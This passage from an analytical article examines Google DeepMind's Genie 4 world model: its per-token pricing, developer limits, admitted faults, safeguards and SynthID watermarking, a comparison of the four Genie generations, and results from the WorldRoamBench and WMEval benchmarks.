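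A community gallery lets subscribers look at worlds other people have made. It should give a broader view of the model than Google's own examples, but people who post there also tend to choose their best results, so anyone judging by the gallery will overestimate how often Genie 4 produces a good world.

### What a minute costs

Developers got access on 19 November through the Gemini API, which lets other companies' software use Google's models, and through AI Studio, Google's website for trying them out. A world can start from text, a picture or both. AI Studio has an interactive canvas and sample applications, so a developer can explore a world before writing any code.

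Google DeepMind charges for Genie 4 by the token. Video with stereo sound costs $17.50 per million tokens, and each frame counts as 240:

- 240 × 24 frames = 5,760 tokens per second
- 5,760 × 60 seconds = 345,600 tokens per minute
- 345,600 × $17.50 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $6.05 per minute

A full two-minute session costs about $12.10, and there is no free tier. The $200 that the AI Ultra plan cost in May would buy 33 minutes at this price. Text and picture input costs $1.50 per million tokens, so even a very long prompt adds almost nothing.

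The 240 tokens may also be a clue to how Genie 4 represents its pictures. Squares of 64 by 64 pixels would divide a 720p frame into 20 columns and 12 rows, or exactly 240 squares, with some padding in the last row. If the model works with so few tokens, it needs much less computation to compare each new frame with a long history than it would with squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which would require 3,600 tokens. But the charge also covers the sound, and Google may have chosen 240 because it was a convenient number for billing.

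Google limits developers according to their payment tier:

| Paid tier | Sessions at the same time | Requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | 250 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 |

If every request opens one two-minute world, a developer on the highest tier can generate about 33 hours of experience a day for roughly $12,100. A studio testing a game idea needs only a tiny fraction of that. Training an AI agent by trial and error might take far more, and a conventional game can run on the developer's own computers without a per-minute charge.

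Charges can also continue after the user leaves. Closing the web page or losing the connection doesn't immediately stop the generation, so a developer's program has to send a command to end the session. Because of the two-minute limit, one forgotten session costs at most about $12, and ten at once cost at most about $121.

Like Genie 3's worlds, Genie 4's are temporary, and developers can't reopen one after the session ends. They also can't choose a vertical picture or another frame rate. gen-ai.news lists film planning and early game prototypes among the intended uses. A director could look for camera angles in an invented theatre and keep the recording, but the crew couldn't return to the same theatre later.

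The API makes it practical for outsiders to run careful tests. A researcher could start 60 worlds from the same picture of a red door, look away for 10 seconds in 20 of them, 30 seconds in another 20 and 60 seconds in the last 20, and count how often the door comes back unchanged. With 90-second sessions, the experiment would cost about $544, and it would take two days on the lowest tier. Google has never published such a count for any Genie model.

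### Faults that Google admits

According to Google DeepMind, drift in a Genie 4 world becomes more noticeable over time, after several complex typed changes, and as the user moves around the scene. Typed changes and free movement are the model's main attractions, so a user who makes full use of them will probably notice drift sooner than someone who stands still and watches.

Typed changes do harm, plausibly because they prevent the model from keeping most of the previous frame, which is normally the safest way to predict the next one. An instruction to turn summer into winter forces the model to replace almost everything in sight while preserving the layout. Any window or chimney it misplaces then becomes part of the history for later frames. If the user asks for summer again, the model has to work back from the snowy version.

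Other limitations on the list have hardly changed since Genie 3. The model still can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. For example, one of Google's prompts places the user in the audience at the Royal Opera House after a show. The result may look convincing, but its layout can't be relied on to match the real building. Legible writing still often appears only when the description includes it.

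Google still lists complex interactions between several independent agents as a research problem, and this weakness matters more now that characters can talk. In an argument among three characters, each has to hear the others, wait for a turn and remember who said what, while the model generates all three voices and faces.

Genie 3's list of limitations began with the narrow range of actions that users or agents could perform directly. Genie 4's list omits this, but the controls described on the page are familiar. People move and look around with the keyboard and mouse, and type to make other things happen. A user may be able to make the character pick up a suitcase by typing it, but an AI agent wouldn't learn how to lift one from this, just as with the doors in Genie 3.

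### Checking a world that keeps changing

Google DeepMind says it tested Genie 4 internally to prevent harmful or malicious content, then gave it to trusted testers before the wider release. It describes the model's safeguards as strict and consistent with its policies for other models. The page doesn't include the test results or list which requests the model should refuse, so outsiders can't judge how well the safeguards work.

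Live instructions make the task harder. In Project Genie's original design, software could check the preview picture before the world opened, as it apparently did when it blocked Peters's Disney characters. With Genie 4, a user can start with an empty street and then add a crowd, some uniforms and smoke in separate instructions. Each may be harmless alone, but together they could produce footage of a riot that never happened. A filter that checks each instruction separately would miss this. A better filter would have to check the scene as it changes, quickly enough not to interrupt the session. Google has not explained how it checks changes made during play.

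### What a watermark can prove

Google's Veo can also generate realistic fake video with speech, but Genie 4 lets a person move through an invented event and film it. The camera can shake, swing round when somebody shouts and keep recording for up to two minutes without a cut, all of which viewers often treat as signs that someone was really there. Google's examples include a ski run with a "true found-footage feeling", and a forger could ask for the same quality in a fake attack or accident. At about $6 a minute, the forger could afford to repeat the scene until one version looked right.

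A careful viewer can still look for signs of a fake. Shop signs may be gibberish, a building may change when it comes back into view, and a supposed street in a real city may not match the map. These checks are less useful for a short clip of a room with no writing, especially on a phone screen. Speech adds another problem, because an invented witness can describe things the picture doesn't show, and viewers may believe them.

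Genie 4 is less suitable for impersonating somebody in a live conversation. The developer version doesn't accept live audio, so an impersonator would have to type during the call. Each typed change takes one to two seconds to appear, and the other person might notice the pauses. Faster responses and live audio input would make impersonation easier, but they would also make ordinary conversations with characters more enjoyable.

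The SynthID watermark in both the video and the audio is Google's main safeguard after a clip leaves the application. Marking both is sensible because someone might circulate only the voice. A social network that checks uploads for SynthID could label Genie clips automatically, and a journalist could use a positive result as strong evidence that a clip came from one of Google's models.

A negative result is much less informative. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 suspicious clips. Ten come from Genie 4, 30 come from other companies' generators that don't use SynthID, and 60 are real. Even a perfect SynthID detector would identify only the ten from Genie 4, and a third of the 90 clips that passed would still be fake. Real detectors also make mistakes, and editing, compression or filming a screen can weaken a hidden mark. The Genie 4 page doesn't report how often SynthID survives these changes.

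The watermark also can't warn people by itself, because someone who receives a clip in a private message will see no label unless they or the messaging service checks for the mark. A positive result shows only how a clip was made, so a director's plan for a film scene and a fabricated riot would carry the same mark.

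## The four generations compared

In the table below, P marks details from a scientific paper, G marks details Google has stated elsewhere, and R marks details others have reported. Empty cells are for details Google has not disclosed.

| | Date | Starting prompt | Controls | Resolution | Frame rate | Memory | Coherence time | Sound | Access | What Google published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
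| Genie 1 | February 2024 (P) | Picture (P) | Eight latent actions (P) | 160 × 90 (P) | About 1 fps (P) | 16 frames (P) | | None (P) | None (P) | Full paper (P) |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 (G) | Picture (G) | Keyboard and mouse (G) | 360p (R) | | About 10 seconds (R) | Up to a minute; most examples 10–20 seconds (G) | None (R) | None (R) | Announcement with an outline of the method (G) |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 (G) | Text, later also pictures (G) | Keyboard and typed events (G) | 720p (G) | 24 fps (G) | Up to a minute (G) | A few minutes (G) | None (R) | Chosen testers, then subscribers (G) | Announcement and talk abstract (G) |
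| Genie 4 | October 2026 (G) | Text or picture (G) | Keyboard, mouse and typed changes (G) | 720p (G) | 24 fps (R) | | About a minute (G) | Yes (G) | Subscribers and developers (G) | Model page and developer documentation (G) |

Every P in the table belongs to Genie 1. For the later models, readers have to rely on Google and the press, which is a bigger problem for some columns than for others. Anyone with a subscription can check the resolution and frame rate, and TechSpot described Project Genie's output as 720p video at roughly 24 frames per second, in line with Google's figures. Memory and coherence time are harder to check because someone has to decide how much an object, such as a tree, can change before it counts as a different one.

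### Pixels and memory

The increase in output from Genie 1 to Genies 3 and 4 is easy to calculate:

- Genie 1: 160 × 90 pixels × 1 frame = 14,400 pixels per second
- Genies 3 and 4: 1,280 × 720 pixels × 24 frames = 22,118,400 pixels per second
- Increase: 64 times the pixels per frame × 24 times the frames = 1,536

At its own pace, Genie 1 would have needed almost 26 minutes to generate as many pixels as Genie 3 generates in a second.

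However, Bruce and colleagues used a larger decoder to produce the 360p video demonstrations on Genie 1's website. A 360p frame (640 by 360 pixels) has a quarter as many pixels as a 720p frame, so the increase would be only a factor of 4 × 24 = 96. The larger decoder made the picture sharper, but the dynamics model still generated 920 tokens per frame, so it had no more detail to use when predicting the next one.

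Memory rose from 16 frames in Genie 1, covering 1.6 seconds of action, to about 1,440 frames, covering one minute at 24 frames per second. That is 90 times as many frames but only 37.5 times as much action. The second figure is better for judging whether a character can walk around a house and find the same front door.

The change is even smaller when measured in the user's time. Genie 1 took about 16 seconds to generate its 16 frames, so it began to lose earlier frames after about 16 seconds of use, and one minute is less than four times as long.

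Genie 3's 1,440 frames are also a maximum. Google has given no figure for Genie 4's memory, which could be longer or shorter.

### Where progress stopped or reversed

All of the increase in pixels per second came in the year and a half between February 2024 and August 2025. Resolution and frame rate did not rise in the nearly 15 months between Genie 3 and Genie 4. Google DeepMind improved realism and added sound instead.

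Sessions became shorter with Genie 4. Subscribers can explore a Genie 3 world for up to three minutes, as overfeed.news reported, while Genie 4 stops after two minutes for developers and supports only about one, according to Google DeepMind. In November 2026, Genie 3 was therefore the better choice for wandering through a landscape, but talking characters required Genie 4. Google seems to agree, since Rivas and Kumar added Genie 4 to Project Genie without removing Genie 3.

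Direct control has changed little since Genie 2, although users can now also type instructions. The diagram in the Genie 2 announcement (Parker-Holder et al.) labels the E key "attack", an action that Google does not list among Project Genie's controls.

### More access, less technical detail

Nobody outside Google could use the first two models, but by Genie 4 access had widened to subscribers and developers. Over the same period, Google published less and less about how the models work.

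The Genie 1 paper specifies the model's size, data and training, and compares alternative designs. Google has not disclosed the size or the training data in detail for any later model, but the Genie 2 announcement names the type of model and includes a diagram of its main parts.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter confirm little about how Genie 3 works beyond the fact that it generates frames one after another. The abstract of the team's NeurIPS talk, *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, describes only what the model can do. The Genie 4 page omits even the resolution, which Google gives in its post for developers.

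Google has become more open about how the models behave. It published a few amusing failures with Genie 2, a list of five limitations with Genie 3 and a list of six with Genie 4. It also gives developers prices, session limits and typical delays. This information helps a studio decide whether to use Genie 4, but a researcher would need the missing technical details to understand why objects drift.

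Google has not explained why it stopped publishing detailed papers about Genie. Competition is a likely reason, since Genie 1 was a research project and Genie 4 is a product that Google sells by the minute. A detailed paper would help other companies copy it.

Wider access partly makes up for the loss, because outsiders can test a model without knowing how it works. But Google can change a model on its own servers at any time. It upgraded Genie 3 in November 2026, so test results from October may no longer describe the current version. Google can't change the versions of Genie 1 that researchers rebuilt on their own computers.

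### What benchmarks tested

Genie's developers doubt that anyone can compare world models directly. According to heise online, they think companies are building very different things under the same name, and that the field is about where language models were in 2021. Even two models with the same keyboard controls can be hard to compare, because pressing W for a second might correctly move the character one metre in one model and five metres in the other.

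*Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, lists user control, memory over long sessions and fast responses as technical bottlenecks. Benchmarks have only recently begun to test them. WorldModelBench (2025) judged whether generated videos obeyed physical laws, but not whether a model responded correctly to a user's actions.

Most newer benchmarks do test this, but many leave Genie out. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) lists six other benchmarks for interactive world models. Five of them (WildWorld, iWorld-Bench, WorldOlympiad, MIND and WorldMark) tested no closed models, so they did not include Genie. The sixth, *WBench* (2026), covered two closed models but used clips of about 5 to 10 seconds, too short to test a memory of one minute.

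Xu and colleagues' benchmark includes Genie 3. Each model receives an opening picture and a series of key presses lasting 10 to 60 seconds. The more than 1,000 test cases cover nature, cities and interiors. Control, picture quality, physics and memory each make up a quarter of the overall score.

To score control, software estimates the camera's movement in the generated video and works out which keys would have produced it. It then compares these with the keys the model received, separately for each group of four frames, so later movement can't make up for a missed key press.

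The memory test sends the user out along a path and back again. A simple test would compare the picture at the start with the picture at the end, but a model that walks back slightly too slowly would then fail even if it remembered everything. Xu and colleagues instead reconstruct two three-dimensional point clouds, one from the outward journey and one from the return, and align them. The score is

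memory = 2RA ÷ (R + A).

*R* falls if something seen on the way out is missing on the way back, and *A* falls if something new has appeared. The memory score combines the two, so either error lowers it. For example, if a model redraws every building in a square but adds a tower, *R* might be 1 and *A* 0.5, giving a memory score of about 0.67.

In the first-person view, Genie 3 ranked first overall among about a dozen models. It also ranked first for physics and memory, but eighth for control and ninth for picture quality. The four parts have equal weight, so its lead in physics and memory must have outweighed its deficits in control and picture quality.

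Genie 3's first place in this benchmark is the best independent evidence that it has an unusually good memory. Most of the authors work for Alibaba or Chinese universities, and Alibaba makes Happy Oyster, the other closed model that the benchmark describes. A company has little reason to favour a competitor, so the result is more convincing than if Google had run the test.

The result is only relative, since Xu and colleagues conclude that no model reliably meets all four requirements and that even the best scores only moderately. Memory deteriorated most sharply as sessions became longer. No test lasted more than 60 seconds, so the benchmark could not show when Genie 3's memory runs out.

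Genie 3's low rank for picture quality is also ambiguous. Software rated the sharpness and attractiveness of each frame, and half of the score depended on how far those ratings fell during the session. Genie 3 might have lost points because its pictures got worse or because the software rated them low from the start.

The physics scores have a different weakness. Each model is judged on a somewhat different set of cases, because the benchmark excludes videos in which the model produces little movement or the software loses track of the character. A model that often failed to respond could therefore avoid some of the hardest cases.

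### Fifteen rows of dominoes

In *WMEval*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared six world models with a conventional simulator, the Unity game engine. They built nine scenes in Unity and ran the same actions there and in the world models, each of which started from a picture of the scene. Unity records every object's exact position and speed, but software had to estimate these from the videos the world models generated.

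One of the six was Project Genie. When the paper appeared in October 2026, subscribers could use only Genie 3 there, so the Project Genie results almost certainly apply to that model.

In the domino test, a ball rolls into an object and knocks it over, starting a chain of further falls. A vision-language model judged each video by answering questions about it. Genie completed the whole chain in 3 of 15 attempts, while Unity's videos passed 13 times out of 15. A simulator with fixed rules should get the sequence right every time, so the judge probably made a few mistakes. Even so, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

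Genie did much better on the separate stages. The judge answered 90 per cent of the questions about individual moments correctly, compared with 100 per cent for Unity. If every stage had succeeded 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of four would have survived about 66 per cent of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

The actual rate was 20 per cent. The two measures differ slightly, but the gap between them suggests that collisions in Genie often look convincing without having the right consequences. The result also depended on the ball's path. Genie failed all ten attempts in which the ball struck directly or at a glancing angle, and succeeded in three of the remaining five.

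Hu and colleagues also measured whether things moved in the direction the user commanded. A score of 1 means movement in exactly that direction, 0 means movement at a right angle to it, and −1 means movement in the opposite direction. Genie scored 0.99 in the domino scene and 0.98 in a scene with a mirrored ball. In a third scene, with a ball among ramps and obstacles, it averaged −0.33 and varied widely between attempts. This poor result fits Genie's low rank for control in WorldRoamBench, and the differences between scenes mean a player's experience could vary a lot from one world to another.

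Moving in the right direction did not guarantee the right result. In a racing scene, Genie turned the car as instructed but finished 9.39 metres from the correct position. Its average error in momentum and kinetic energy was 25.7 per cent. Kinetic energy depends on the square of speed,

E = ½mv²,

so even a modest error in speed makes a large difference. A car that steadily drove about 16 per cent too fast would have a combined error of roughly this size. A player might not notice, but an engineer testing a braking system would get the wrong stopping distance.

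Billiards gave a similar result. Genie's ball ended up only 0.83 metres from the correct place, but its momentum and energy were wrong by 26.8 per cent. When Hu and colleagues ran the same measuring software on Unity's own video, the error was 4.9 per cent, so the software explains only a small part of Genie's error.

Ordinary measures of picture quality would have missed much of this. In the domino scene, pictures from Genie and an open model called LingBot-World were almost equally similar to Unity's at the moments of contact, but this similarity score does not show that Genie usually broke the chain of events. FVD, the video quality measure that Bruce and colleagues used for Genie 1, has the same weakness.

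Several of the authors work for Unity, which benefits if people believe game engines handle physics better than world models. The benchmark also treats Unity's physics as the correct answer, although a game engine only approximates reality. The authors themselves describe their liquid simulation as stylised. They have published their code and scenes, so other researchers can check them for bias.

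### Open models on the same tests

The other five models in WMEval are open, so researchers can download and run them. They include Matrix-Game 3.0 and LingBot-World, which is from a team called Robbyant and was the strongest of the five in the comparisons below. LingBot-World has one version controlled by actions and another controlled by camera movements, and its scores come from whichever version suited the test.

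| Test in WMEval | Ideal score | Genie | LingBot-World | Matrix-Game 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball in the commanded direction | 1 | −0.33 | 1.00 | |
| Keeping a character the same during a full turn, billiards | 100% | 29.8% | 88.1% | 16.0% |
| Keeping a character the same during a full turn, mirrored ball | 100% | 84.9% | 65.0% | 4.7% |
| Error in distances during a full turn, garden | 0% | 117.5% | 55.1% | 37.6% |
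| Keeping the original scene in view, lighting test | 100% | 96.5% | 100% | 14.4% |
| Disagreement between shadows about the sun's direction | 0° | 65.8° | 60.1° | 59.1° |

LingBot-World beats Genie in five of the six rows. Its advantage in the billiards scene is far larger than the variation between attempts. Genie's lead with the mirrored ball is less certain, because each model had only five attempts and the scores varied by about 21 points for Genie and 13 for LingBot-World. The small difference in the sun's direction could also be due to chance. All three models drew shadows that implied several suns.

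The two models were about equally good at following a written description. Hu and colleagues found no statistically meaningful difference between their scores.

One good score can mislead. Matrix-Game 3.0 had a smaller distance error in the garden than Genie or LingBot-World, but it lost the original scene for most of the lighting test and changed its characters almost completely when the camera turned. The older Matrix-Game 2.0 was slightly more accurate than Genie at billiards, but in the racing scene it moved the camera past a car that stayed parked.

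Genie can do badly in WMEval's garden test and still rank first for memory in WorldRoamBench because the two benchmarks make different comparisons. WMEval compares Genie's garden with Unity's, while WorldRoamBench compares a generated world with its own earlier appearance. Genie's average distance error in the garden was above 100 per cent, which is possible only if some objects appear more than twice as far away as they should. If Genie placed a tree too far away and kept it there, it would do badly in the first comparison and well in the second. A player would be happy with that tree, but a robot trained in the garden would learn the wrong distance.

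Hu and colleagues compare only Genie and Unity on the domino measure, so their result doesn't show whether an open model handles chains of events better. Xu and colleagues report that open models lag behind the leaders in mechanics, which includes collisions and gravity. They found that models often let the user walk in the right direction but straight through a solid obstacle.

None of these scores measures resolution, frame rate or the delay after a key press, where Genie 3 may have an advantage. Hu and colleagues ran the open models on one machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips, but the scores don't measure how long a user would wait for each frame.

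An open model has practical advantages that scores don't measure. A laboratory can keep the same version for years, run it for as long as its computers allow and examine what happens inside the model when an object changes. A laboratory using Genie has to accept Google's session limits and whichever version Google is running.

Neither benchmark included Genie 4, which opened to the public after both had appeared. A researcher could repeat the domino test's 15 attempts with Genie 4 in one afternoon under Google DeepMind's limits for developers.
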